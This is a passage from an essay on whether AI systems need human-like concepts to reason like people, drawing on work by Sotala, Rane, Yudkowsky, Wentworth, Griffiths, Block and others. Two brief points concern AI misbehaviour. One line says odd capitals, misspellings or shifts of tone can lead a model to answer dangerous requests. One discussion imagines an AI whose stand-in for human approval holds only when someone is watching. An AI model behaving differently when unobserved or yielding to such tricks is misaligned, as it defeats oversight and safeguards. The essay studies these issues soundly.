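He notes that something similar happened when people invented aeroplanes. Landowners had rarely needed to think about how high their property went until they had to ask whether they could forbid aircraft from crossing it. Courts and legislators eventually decided that ownership reached only to a limited height. Sotala guesses that they decided this because a plane high overhead does the owner no harm, and because flying would be impractical if pilots needed permission from everyone below.

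This history doesn't fit the argument perfectly. Extending property boundaries upward forever would have been the simpler rule, but the courts rejected it because they considered what ownership was for. The two sides also shared the dimension of height and still disagreed, so having the same components did not guarantee that they would extend the concept of ownership in the same way. A machine that represented space using strange dimensions might also have reached the courts' verdict if it had understood what landowners and pilots wanted. But it would then have needed to have concepts such as HARM and CONVENIENCE and extend them as people do.

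Stuart Armstrong has since worked on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (Filan, 2022), he and Filan discuss when such an extension is possible and whether there is only one right way to make it.

### Mistaking what someone knows for what they want

An AI usually has to work out people's purposes from what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for finding the goals that would make a person's actions sensible. The standard versions assume that the person pictures the situation as accurately as the program does. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied what happens when this assumption is false. For example, a person who doesn't know about bike lanes may stand in one while waiting to cross the road. A naive observer could conclude that this person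 wants to be hit by a bicycle.

They compared an observer that allows for the person's simplified picture with one that ignores it. Each observer infers the person's goals and then acts on them in the real situation. The difference between their results has an upper limit:

difference ≤ D × R × γ / (1 − γ)²

D measures how inaccurate the person's beliefs are about what leads to what. R is the size of the largest reward at stake, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when later rewards count for more. If the person's beliefs are accurate, D is 0 and so is the difference. Otherwise the limit can be very large, because the last term is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. Since this is a maximum, the result shows that misunderstanding someone's concepts can lead to a badly wrong view of their values, but not that it must.

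Rane and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by simulating people walking through mazes. The mazes were based on a story about Alice, who would rather have coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. She assumes that all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. In the mazes, a pink square stood for the bakery, a yellow square for the restaurant, and blue blocks for the buildings. Some blocks had a paler "notch" that a walker could pass through. The four simulated walkers differed in which colour they preferred and whether they noticed the notches, and each crossed three mazes.

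The hard case was the walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches, and who could reach the pink square in only one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. The standard program confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow. A program that accounted for both the walker's goals and understanding of notches correctly inferred a preference for pink.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same walks to 100 people and asked them what each walker preferred and whether the walker had realised that the notches were passable. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% identified the preferred colour. In the hard case 70% did, well above chance, but nearly a third made the same mistake as the standard program. People's answers correlated more closely with the program that considered both possibilities (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), although these correlations are based on only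 four cases. The instructions had warned participants that a walker might not be paying attention to notches, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would think of this unprompted.

The experiment is good evidence that an observer needs to take other people's concepts into account, but weaker evidence that the observer's own concepts must have the same components. The successful program's picture of the maze differed from the walker's. It included the notches, and the program could also represent someone who didn't know about them. The researchers had given the program exactly the two pictures it needed to compare, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more features. A machine with very different components might never consider the picture a person actually has, but these mazes could not test that.

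In their 2024 paper, Rane and colleagues propose that communication with an AI should work as well as communication between people. This doesn't require identical concepts, since two people can talk about apples without trouble even if one thinks of a sweet red apple and the other of a tart green one. Rane and colleagues leave it to experiments to establish how much conceptual agreement is needed.

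### Copying how people form concepts

Engineers who want to avoid unfamiliar components have no agreed list of human ones to build in instead. Sotala's 2015 paper, *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, proposes copying the process that produces the human ones. According to the summary published by MIRI, the research institute he was associated with, he begins with concepts such as well-being and rights, which nobody can define formally. He reviews evidence that the brain forms its concepts using a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. If so, an AI with similar mechanisms might form similar concepts.

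In response to Sotala's announcement, *My new paper*, a reader asked how anyone could specify a concept without defining it. Another reader suggested that you can teach someone about the moon by describing it precisely or by pointing at it, and Sotala agreed that this was roughly what he meant. Pointing works only if the learner picks out what the teacher intended, so he wants the AI to form concepts by human methods. A grant summary in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) states his premise that an AI must understand human values to respect them, and that this understanding requires concepts similar to ours.

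Sotala lists several obstacles. One is that human thought depends on having a human body. On some theories, a person's concept of a dog includes the sight and sound of dogs and the movements for throwing a ball to one, which a system trained on text has never made. Another is that human thinking contains leftovers from evolution, which an engineer would have no reason to include except to copy human thinking. A third is that concepts are social. The limits of land ownership came from courts and legislators, and no individual could have discovered them by studying land. One reader objected that Sotala had called these "complications" when they were core problems, and Sotala agreed to change the word.

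How the brain learns partly determines how serious the evolutionary obstacle is. In the discussion below Sotala's essay, Jacob Cannell argued that the cortex uses one general-purpose learning method for everything from vision to physics, much as an artificial network does. Sotala thought the evidence for this was good, but expected evolution to have tuned the method for tasks that mattered to our ancestors, such as dealing with other people. If he is right, a general learning method without that tuning would reproduce many human concepts but might miss some of the social and moral ones, which he most wanted an AI to have.

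The remaining obstacle is checking whether the copying has worked. Sotala borrows a method from neuroscience, in which researchers train a program to recognise what people are thinking about from one kind of brain scan and test it on another. Shinkareva and colleagues did this with pictures and words for tools and dwellings. They trained a program on scans of all but one participant reading the words, then tested whether it could categorise scans of the remaining person looking at the pictures. It succeeded reliably for 8 of the 12 participants. Sotala suggests looking for a similar translation between a person's brain activity and an AI's internal states. Success would show that the person and the AI organise concepts similarly, but not that they would extend those concepts in the same way.

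### Concepts that may not translate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, makes the stronger claim that the parts of an AI's thoughts will be so foreign that they may have no usable translation into ours. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) writes that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". His example is GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He says that nobody knew what it was thinking, and that even if researchers could see past the numbers inside it, they would very likely find little that made sense in human terms.

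He gives little direct support for this, but the previous item on his list provides a reason. Words reveal only the surface of human thought, so a system that learns to imitate our words has no access to what lies beneath them. It might produce the same sentences using quite different parts.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) tries to identify the belief behind his disagreement with Yudkowsky. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world's structure leads many different learners to the same concepts. Wentworth accepts it, but gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being right. He thinks Yudkowsky's fears could come true even if human concepts can be translated faithfully into the AI's internal language, because a translation might be so long that engineers would need great precision to get it right.

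He illustrates this with an imaginary AI that models the whole world, including people, as quantum fields, and so can predict what people will say. It could pass an exam by predicting which answers the examiner would mark as correct, without ever reasoning with the examiner's concepts. Another participant in the discussion asked why that would matter, since the AI could always predict whether a person would call something a company or accept a plan. The reply was that this works while there is a real person to predict. When nobody is there to judge, the AI has to rely on its own internal stand-in for human approval, which may match actual approval only in the situations where someone was watching.

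An AI whose concepts had no connection to ours would also be at a disadvantage. David Jilk argued in the same discussion that an AI that couldn't grasp what people want couldn't grasp their physics books either, and would have to rediscover science from scratch. This is a good reply to the idea that an AI's concepts might be completely untranslatable into ours, but it doesn't apply to an AI that shares our concept of an electron and lacks some of our other concepts.

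Yudkowsky's own comments were closer to this partial view. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected more divergence in concepts to do with action, and most of all in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker works. EASY TO UNDERSTAND is an example, because easiness is not a feature of the environment, and an AI that never experiences effort may have no use for the idea. He thinks human values are also heavily reflective. Lucius Bushnaq replied that an AI which predicts people would still need a concept of the values they profess, because people use those values to understand themselves and this affects what they do. Wentworth later conceded that an AI would not use such concepts as a human does, but thought it might still have them.

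### The description-length reply

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that a learner's starting vocabulary matters much in the long run. Suppose that each learner measures a concept's simplicity by the length of its shortest description in the learner's own language, and that both languages are powerful enough to express any rule a computer could follow. Then someone can write a translator from either language to the other. If K is the length of the shortest description, for any concept h,

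K in language A ≤ K in language B + c

Here c is the length of the translator from B to A, which depends on the two languages but not on the concept. However complicated h becomes, the difference between its lengths in the two languages never exceeds a fixed amount, so enough evidence should outweigh it.

For example, suppose that a learner raised on GRUE needs 30 more bits to describe the green hypothesis than the grue one, and that it halves its initial confidence in a hypothesis for every extra bit. It begins by favouring grue by about a billion to one (2 to the power of 30). Each observation that is twice as likely if emeralds are green as if they are grue halves those odds, so after thirty such observations the learner no longer favours grue.

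But the two hypotheses have to disagree about the observations. An emerald examined in 2049 is equally likely under both, so it leaves the odds at a billion to one, as would a million more like it. The same is true of points on the ground in the rectangle example. The constant becomes irrelevant where evidence distinguishes the candidates, but otherwise it still decides between them. The learner often lacks such evidence for edge cases, because they are unlike the cases it has seen. A single observation on which the hypotheses disagree can shift the odds more than any number on which they agree, which suggests that people who want a machine to share a concept should look for cases where its rule and theirs give different answers.

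The size of the constant matters too. For GREEN and GRUE it is the length of one short definition. For everything that human bodies, evolution and societies contribute to our concepts, it could be enormous, and Wentworth reads Yudkowsky as saying, in effect, that it is. In the most extreme case he considers, the translation would not fit inside the AI. The theorem also doesn't help a learner that cannot express the rule, as a Flatlander cannot express a roof. Real neural networks don't search for the shortest description of their data, so the theorem is at best a rough guide to what they will do.

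But a learner has to learn the translator between its own vocabulary and the human one only once. After that, it can describe human concepts briefly, including ones it has never met before. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing could have learned much of this translator, whatever vocabulary it started with. Defenders can answer that the model learned the translator from examples too, and that several translators may fit those examples. Whether the remaining differences do harm depends on how much disagreement is tolerable. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that a system can generalise in somewhat alien ways and still be reliable enough.

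## The argument that only the resulting reasoning has to match

On one view, a machine can reason like a human without having parts like ours, as long as it reaches the conclusions that people reach, makes the mistakes they make, and extends what it has learned as they do. This view draws on functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by the role they play. For example, the belief that it is raining is whatever state is normally caused by rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, causes someone to pick up an umbrella. A pattern of activity in neurons can play that role, and functionalists see no reason why a pattern of numbers in a computer couldn't.

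### A belief that nobody can find in the program

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard a programmer criticise a rival's chess program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could expect to chase the program's queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early", and the habit emerged from other processes working together.

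Dennett argued that we can predict a system by describing its beliefs, even if it has no separate internal state for each one. A player who wants to beat a chess program does better to ask what it is trying to do than to trace its calculations. Someone who searches a machine for a separate state matching each human belief may be looking for something that people don't have either.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees that such descriptions are useful but denies that they always describe beliefs. He imagines several ways the program could have come to bring its queen out early. The program might consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only when no other piece has a good enough move. If it also rates moves by how aggressive they are, few moves will score well early in the game, and it will turn to the queen too soon. Or it might use poor tactics for controlling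 the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. In that case, the habit depends on the opponents as well as the program. Cummins compares this to directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon", which lead to his house without stating where it is.

Even if the program contained an instruction to bring the queen out early, Cummins wouldn't call it a belief, because the program carries out the instruction without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. A belief has to be usable as a premise in reasoning and open to revision in light of evidence. A person who believed in early queen moves could defend the policy, or give it up after losing five games.

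These versions of the program would play alike against familiar opponents and differently against others. For instance, if the habit depends on opponents exploiting the program's tactics, it should disappear against a beginner who can't exploit them. Cummins's objection is therefore a good reason not to infer a belief from a few games. But it doesn't give us reason to require human-like parts, because his conditions concern what a belief does, and a functionalist can accept them.

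Cummins describes two reasoners who do the same thing for different reasons. An experienced repairer follows the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in". A novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and has to work out from this that the plug is worth checking. Both check the plug, but Cummins expects the novice to be slower and to make different kinds of mistakes. A machine that copied the expert's rule would match people's conclusions but miss the novice's errors. But both reasoners could be human, so there is more than one human pattern of errors to match.

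### Marr's levels of analysis

In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which we can study anything that processes information. We can use them to describe where two reasoners are alike and where they differ. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to AI and repeats Marr's example of a cash register. The rules of arithmetic explain why the total doesn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items, whatever is inside the register.

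| Level | Question | For a cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what is the ideal solution? | Adding up prices |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | Decimal digits with carrying, or binary numbers |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps? | Gears or microchips |

Two cash registers can solve the same problem using different representations, and some neural networks add numbers by methods that schools don't teach. In Marr's terms, those who think only the reasoning has to match want the machine to resemble people at the computational level, but not necessarily at the algorithmic level. The levels are harder to separate if the machine must also make human errors. Psychologists use people's mistakes and reaction times as clues to the algorithm, because describing the ideal solution doesn't explain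 why people make mistakes. A machine with a very different algorithm could still reproduce human errors, but that would be more of a coincidence unless its training rewarded it for doing so.

Observers can also easily mistake the problem a system is solving. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, now an old model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29. They attribute this to "30" occurring more often in ordinary writing. Someone who had tested the model only on lists of 30 letters would have concluded that it could count.

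Other errors of GPT-4 were more human. The probabilities of any two events A and B should satisfy

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If the chance of rain is 50%, the chance of wind is 40% and the chance of both is 30%, then the chance of at least one is 60% (50 + 40 − 30). When researchers ask people for the four probabilities separately, the answers tend to break this rule in a consistent way, and GPT-4's answers broke it similarly. So a model could resemble people in one kind of error but not in another.

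### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give the most developed recent argument of this kind in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* They argue that symbols may describe the problem that people and networks both solve without being the mechanism in either. For example, a grammar specifies which sentences belong to a language, so it describes what a child has to learn. It doesn't follow that the child's brain stores and applies the grammar's rules.

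The argument has three steps. The traditional evidence for symbols in the head is that people combine ideas freely, produce endless new sentences and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do these things to a comparable degree. So these abilities are no longer good evidence that human thinking consists of operations on symbols.

As evidence that AI systems can combine ideas, they cite an image generator that could draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, and a language model that proved in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. As evidence of novelty, they cite an analysis of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which found that about 67% of the sentences it generated had a grammatical structure that didn't appear in its training data. Mistakes could explain some of this novelty, since an ungrammatical sentence like "the dog are barking" is also unlikely to be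 in the data, but most of the new sentences were grammatical.

Learning from few examples depends on a learner's inductive biases, which lead it to prefer one generalisation over another when the examples allow both. Suppose someone learns that "1, 2 → 3" is valid and has to suggest another valid string. A learner who is thinking of the number line may offer "3, 4 → 5", while one who prefers to reuse familiar characters may offer "3, 4 → 3". Networks used to have weak or unhelpful biases, but engineers can now improve these biases through meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at new ones. If shape defines the category in every training problem, the network becomes biased towards categorising by shape in new problems. After suitable training, a network could learn simple artificial languages from a few examples.

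The most relevant evidence concerns human errors. When people learn artificial systems of rules, they often take shortcuts that break the rules, and their answers vary. Networks trained on such tasks predict this pattern of answers better than purely symbolic models, which follow the rules too consistently. Both people and language models are also worse at judging whether an argument is logically valid when its content conflicts with what is known about the world.

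Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that the match is incomplete. Odd capitals, misspellings or a change of tone could lead a language model to answer a dangerous request it should have refused. Image generators sometimes gave a property to the wrong object or did poorly on rare combinations. Language models learn from trillions of words, whereas a person needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million, and models trained on that few were much less capable. In 2025, the researchers still saw a gap between networks and people in combining ideas, though it was smaller than ever before.

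The argument succeeds against anyone who infers symbols directly from behaviour. It doesn't show that human minds lack symbols, because the networks may have developed symbols of their own, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma allows. Griffiths and colleagues think that networks may turn out to implement traditional symbol systems or to work in a completely different way, and that the truth is probably somewhere in between. The argument is also weaker against the experiments on object files and infants, which provided evidence about the form in which people store information and didn't rely on fluent or inventive behaviour.

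Griffiths and colleagues also ask how much a system that behaves like people must work like them, and they don't claim to know. Researchers have trained a language model called Centaur to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, but even a model that predicts those choices well may do so in an unfamiliar way.

### Two ways of counting to sixty

People provide some evidence that similar reasoning doesn't require similar internal workings. In *It's as Simple as One, Two, Three*, Feynman (1988) describes trying to find out what affected his sense of time. He counted silently to 60, which regularly took him about 48 seconds, while doing other things. He found that he could read while counting but couldn't speak. In a recording transcribed in Qualia Computing's *Ways of Thinking* (2021), he explains that he was in effect saying the numbers to himself. He could even count lines of newspaper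 type at the same time, by seeing them in groups of three, three, three and one instead of naming numbers.

The statistician John Tukey was amazed that anyone could read while counting. He could recite "Mary had a little lamb" while counting and still finish on time, but he couldn't read. He counted by picturing a tape with numbers on it going by, which interfered with reading but not with speaking.

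Timing alone would not have revealed this difference between the two men. It affects their behaviour only when they have a second task to do, and it would be odd to say that one of them wasn't counting like a human. The story involves only two people and relies partly on their descriptions of their own minds, although the pattern of interference supports those descriptions. It also doesn't show that they had different constituents, since both went through the same numbers in the same order and differed in whether they heard or saw them. A machine could differ from both men far more than they differed from each other.

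### How many concepts of a finch?

People also differ in their common concepts. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimated how many versions of a common concept exist in the population. They recruited 1,799 people and gave each of them one animal or one American politician to think about. Someone given "finch" judged which of two other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, was more similar to a finch, and did this for all 36 pairs of the other nine animals. Each question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing.

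A statistical model then grouped people who gave similar answers. It favoured fewer groups unless the answers justified more, and it allowed for the inconsistency seen in the repeated questions. With about 100 people per concept, it found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. The researchers also used an ecologists' method for estimating how many species a survey has missed, and concluded that the whole population has at least ten to thirty versions of even common nouns. The chance that two random people shared a version of an animal concept ranged from 14% to 70%, depending on the animal.

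People were largely unaware of this. They tended to guess that about two thirds of others would agree with them, even about answers that almost nobody else gave. In a second experiment, another 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features. They agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but not on whether seals are graceful. The number of versions was similar to that in the first experiment.

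This is awkward for anyone who wants a machine to have the human concept of a finch, since people don't seem to share a single concept. It also fits Rane and colleagues' point that people can communicate without identical concepts, which *Avoiding Conflict* argues more generally.

But the researchers could only detect differences in people's concepts through differences in their conclusions, so the experiment doesn't show that different concepts lead to the same conclusions. It's also unclear how much these differences matter outside the experiment. Few people ever need to decide whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and those who disagree about it may agree about everything they need to know about finches. Some of the disagreement about animals' features may also come from the words for the features, since two people with the same concept of a seal could mean different things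 by "graceful".

Marti and colleagues mention an older study by the linguist William Labov that found a similar pattern in the use of "cup" and "bowl". People disagreed more about containers of unusual height or width than about typical ones. This fits the prediction that learners diverge first where examples are sparse, and it shows that members of the same species can diverge in such cases.

### Knowing about colour without sight

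People who have been blind from birth learn about colour without seeing it, so studying them is a good way to test whether a concept must be built from the same sensory parts in everyone. Blind adults know, for example, that orange is more like red than like blue. The philosopher John Locke underestimated what blind people could learn when he thought that one who heard that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be a texture.

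Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked people how likely it was that two objects of the same kind, picked at random, would have the same colour. Blind and sighted participants both thought this likely for natural things such as lemons and unlikely for manufactured ones such as cars, except for things like stop signs, whose colour matters to their function. The two groups also made nearly identical judgments about invented objects from an imaginary island. Participants couldn't have memorised those answers, so they must have worked them out from an understanding of why things have colours. Barratt, who reported the study for the British Psychological Society, thinks blind people almost certainly acquire this understanding through language.

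Blind participants agreed with one another much less than sighted participants did when naming the colours of particular objects, so the two groups shared the principles more than the facts. The experiment is good evidence that people can reason alike about colour without having had the same experiences of it. It is weaker evidence that similar reasoning can come from different parts, because blind and sighted people may share the parts that matter here, such as concepts of natural things, manufactured things and purposes.

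An earlier study of animals found more disagreement. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) had 20 blind and 20 sighted people sort 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Colour is the easiest of the three to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly from sighted people's descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people were instead inferring an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, knowing that robins are birds is enough to infer that they have wings and feathers, but not that they have red breasts.

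This inference fails when an animal is an exception to its kind. Half the blind participants thought hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, while almost all the sighted ones knew hippos have bare skin. But the inference can also be more accurate than sight. Most blind participants said sharks have scales, as fish generally do, while most sighted ones said sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily. When asked to choose the odd one out in shape from a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, most sighted participants chose the parrot and most blind participants chose the giraffe.

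A shared culture and a shared method of inference were therefore not enough to guarantee the same conclusions about particular animals. The disagreements were greatest where an animal's kind is a poor guide to its appearance, roughly as one would expect if different information leads to different judgments in exceptional cases. But these are disagreements about facts, and good descriptions could quickly correct many of them. Few people would deny that someone who thinks hippos are furry reasons like a human.

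Brain scans provide more direct evidence of how people represent concepts. According to *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), some regions support knowledge of objects' colours only in sighted people, while a region in the left temporal lobe supports it in both sighted and blind people. So sighted people seem to have a form of colour knowledge that blind people lack. A functionalist can say that blind people manage well without it. A defender of shared parts can answer that they manage because of the region both groups use, and the scans don't show which of them is right. Conversely, people with similar brain organisation can evidently still disagree. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people differed in how alike they judged various birds to be, even though the brains of blind people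 were still specialised for thinking about living things.

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various manufactured objects would have. All of them gave more colours to things like a fairy-tale book, where colour serves a purpose, than to things like an instruction manual. On average, an individual blind person's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the sighted group's answers, while GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.50 with those of an individual blind or sighted person.

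The researchers also compared the differences between answers within matched pairs, such as how many more colours the fairy-tale book has than the manual. GPT-4's differences agreed fairly well with blind people's (0.60) but not reliably with sighted people's (0.23). That would make sense if GPT-4 and blind people both rely on what they have learned from language, although the researchers don't think they learn from it in the same way. GPT-4's explanation of its answer about manuals began "Most I've seen", which is a sighted person's reason and can't have been its own. A machine's human-sounding explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it reached its answer.

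### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. The philosopher Ned Block objected that how the behaviour comes about matters too. The same arm movements might be a throw or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on their mental cause.

Block's best-known example is a machine that stores all its replies in advance. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many sensible ways. Block supposes that programmers have listed them all and written a sensible reply for each point in each one. The machine looks up the conversation so far and outputs the stored reply. It could discuss anything with anyone, and make human mistakes if the programmers had included them, but Block argues that it would have no intelligence of its own.

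A lookup table of responses written by programmers could pass every test that fits within a time limit, including tests of errors and unfamiliar cases, without doing any reasoning to compare with ours. This is a serious problem for the view that only outputs matter. It would be strange to say that the table reasons like a human merely because its programmers reasoned that way when they wrote the responses.

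The usual reply is that Block's lookup table example rules out some internal structures without requiring a human one, and Block did not claim that only one kind of structure can produce intelligence. Functionalists can also agree with him that the table is not intelligent, because none of its entries functions as a belief. A reasoner's belief that it is raining would influence its answers to thousands of different questions, whereas the table's entry for a conversation about rain has no effect on its entry for a conversation about umbrellas.

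Such a table also could not exist. Suppose that the questioner can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn. The table needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and 1,000ⁿ for turn n. By turn 27 that is 10⁸¹ replies, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰). A machine of practical size has to use the same stored information in many conversations, so a long and unpredictable conversation is evidence that it does more than look up answers. However, it might have stored answers to common questions and seem to reason well until someone asked an uncommon one.

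With this reply, the functionalist concedes that a human-like reasoner needs internal states that combine with one another to produce many different conclusions. Those states start to resemble the reusable constituents that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, though they need not look like symbols, as van Gelder showed with his number codes. The two sides therefore disagree less about constituents once both have ruled out Block's lookup table. Nothing in Block's example suggests that the components of a machine's concepts must resemble ours.

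### Theorems and the people who wrote the training data

In 2026, AI systems proved major theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. A proof is correct if each step follows from what came before, and a computer can check this regardless of how the prover found the proof. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true doesn't need to know whether the system that proved it has human-like concepts.

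These systems' success at proving theorems doesn't establish that reasoning in general can do without human-like parts. A correct proof shows only that the system reached the right conclusion. A more basic problem is that these systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics, and may have acquired many of our concepts in the process. The definitions and theorems in their proofs also often come from human mathematicians. Their success therefore can't show how well a system without human-like parts would do.

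Griffiths and colleagues point out that the networks they discuss behaved in human-like ways only after learning from language, computer code and other material that symbolic systems had produced. Networks that learned from the amount of language a child hears, or from video recorded from a child's point of view, didn't yet have strong symbolic abilities. Children also grow up surrounded by language and later study mathematics, so learning from symbols doesn't make a machine's reasoning any less human. But it does mean that testing whether human-like parts are necessary requires finding out what parts the machine has, which a proof checker can't do.

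## The argument that capable learners end up with similar parts anyway

Engineers wouldn't have to build human-like components into an AI if every capable learner acquired them anyway. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth accepts, the world's structure leads different learners to the same concepts. If so, any AI capable of human-like reasoning would probably have parts like ours, and it would matter much less whether such reasoning requires them.

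### Why different learners might find the same concepts

Wentworth starts from the fact that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away from it. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and speed. But to predict the air's pressure on its container a minute from now, you need only the volume, temperature and amount of air, because collisions quickly scramble everything else. A learner with limited memory, whether a brain or a computer, does well to keep those few quantities and ignore the rest. Wentworth expects everyday concepts such as TREE to be summaries of the same sort.

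*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* says that if the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, most human concepts will have a faithful and reasonably short translation into a strong AI's internal language. A translation of DOG could exist even if the AI built its concept from unfamiliar components. The case for the hypothesis is stronger for some concepts than others. Physics explains why temperature is a good summary of a gas, but nobody has a comparable explanation for HONEST.

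Sotala had suggested something similar in 2015. For a given task and kind of data, there may be a best way to organise the data, which learners would arrive at even if they worked by very different mechanisms. Cannell thought this followed because there is only one best solution once the goal, the constraints and the data are fixed. Real learners never quite find it, but the closer they get, the less their solutions can differ.

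Sotala replied that this makes an AI's concepts human-like only if the organisation that is best for brain cells is also best for a digital computer, and if the brain has evolved something close to it. He doubted that the first assumption was literally true, though engineers could avoid the problem by accepting a design that is less than optimal for a computer. In support of the second, he cited experiments in which people combined sight and touch in a nearly statistically optimal way, but he expected the brain to do much worse at evolutionarily recent tasks such as abstract mathematics.

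Cannell answered the first doubt with an example from vision. An early stage of the visual cortex analyses an image with Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular width and angle. Artificial networks that learn from natural pictures usually develop similar filters, although nobody programs them in. On the second doubt, he thought the brain only had to be good relative to its computing power.

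The filters are good evidence that different learners can converge on the same components, but a stripe detector is very different from a concept such as OWNERSHIP. Another participant pointed out that Cannell's argument assumes a fixed goal, and asked whether anyone knew what goals had shaped the brain. Cannell conceded that the single best solution might have many equivalent encodings. That is a large concession here, because equivalent encodings can have different components.

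### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The current version of the claim, proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), is that neural networks with different designs, goals and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are gradually learning to model the reality that casts them.

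To test this, the researchers needed to compare networks whose vectors have nothing obvious in common. A vision network turned pictures from Wikipedia into vectors, and a language model did the same for their captions. For each picture, the researchers listed the ten pictures with the most similar vectors, and for its caption, the ten captions with the most similar vectors. If four of the captions listed for a picture of a lighthouse belong to pictures on the other list, that picture scores 0.4. The average over all the pictures is the score for that pair of networks.

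Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, including vision models that had never learned from text. But the similarity scores only reached 0.16, meaning that fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain. They also compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones had more similar representations.

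"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons why neural networks might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. Training also tends to favor simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

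They add a proof for an idealised world. Imagine a learner that receives pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together in time from those paired at random. Under certain conditions, the best it can do is to choose vectors such that

inner product of a and b = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ] + a constant

The inner product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The fraction measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. For example, if it is cloudy 20% of the time and rainy 10% of the time, it would be both 2% of the time by chance. If it is both 8% of the time, the fraction is 4. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, the fraction is the same for a learner who sees only the pictures as for one who reads only the descriptions, so both end up with the same inner products.

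Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also expect the argument to fail for systems that do one narrow task, which may be able to rely on shortcuts.

Some philosophical critics accept that networks have become more alike but reject the Platonic explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. This seems mainly a problem of wording, since networks could still converge on one way of representing those statistics. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, which is harder. Suppose an animal enters a certain state whenever it sees a horse, and also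 when it sees a cow on a dark night. The state might mean HORSE, in which case the animal is sometimes mistaken, or it might mean HORSE OR COW IN THE DARK, in which case the animal is always right. Two networks that both responded this way would agree perfectly, but their agreement wouldn't settle what either was representing.

### What later tests found

In 2026, several groups tested whether the reported similarity was real and how far it extended.

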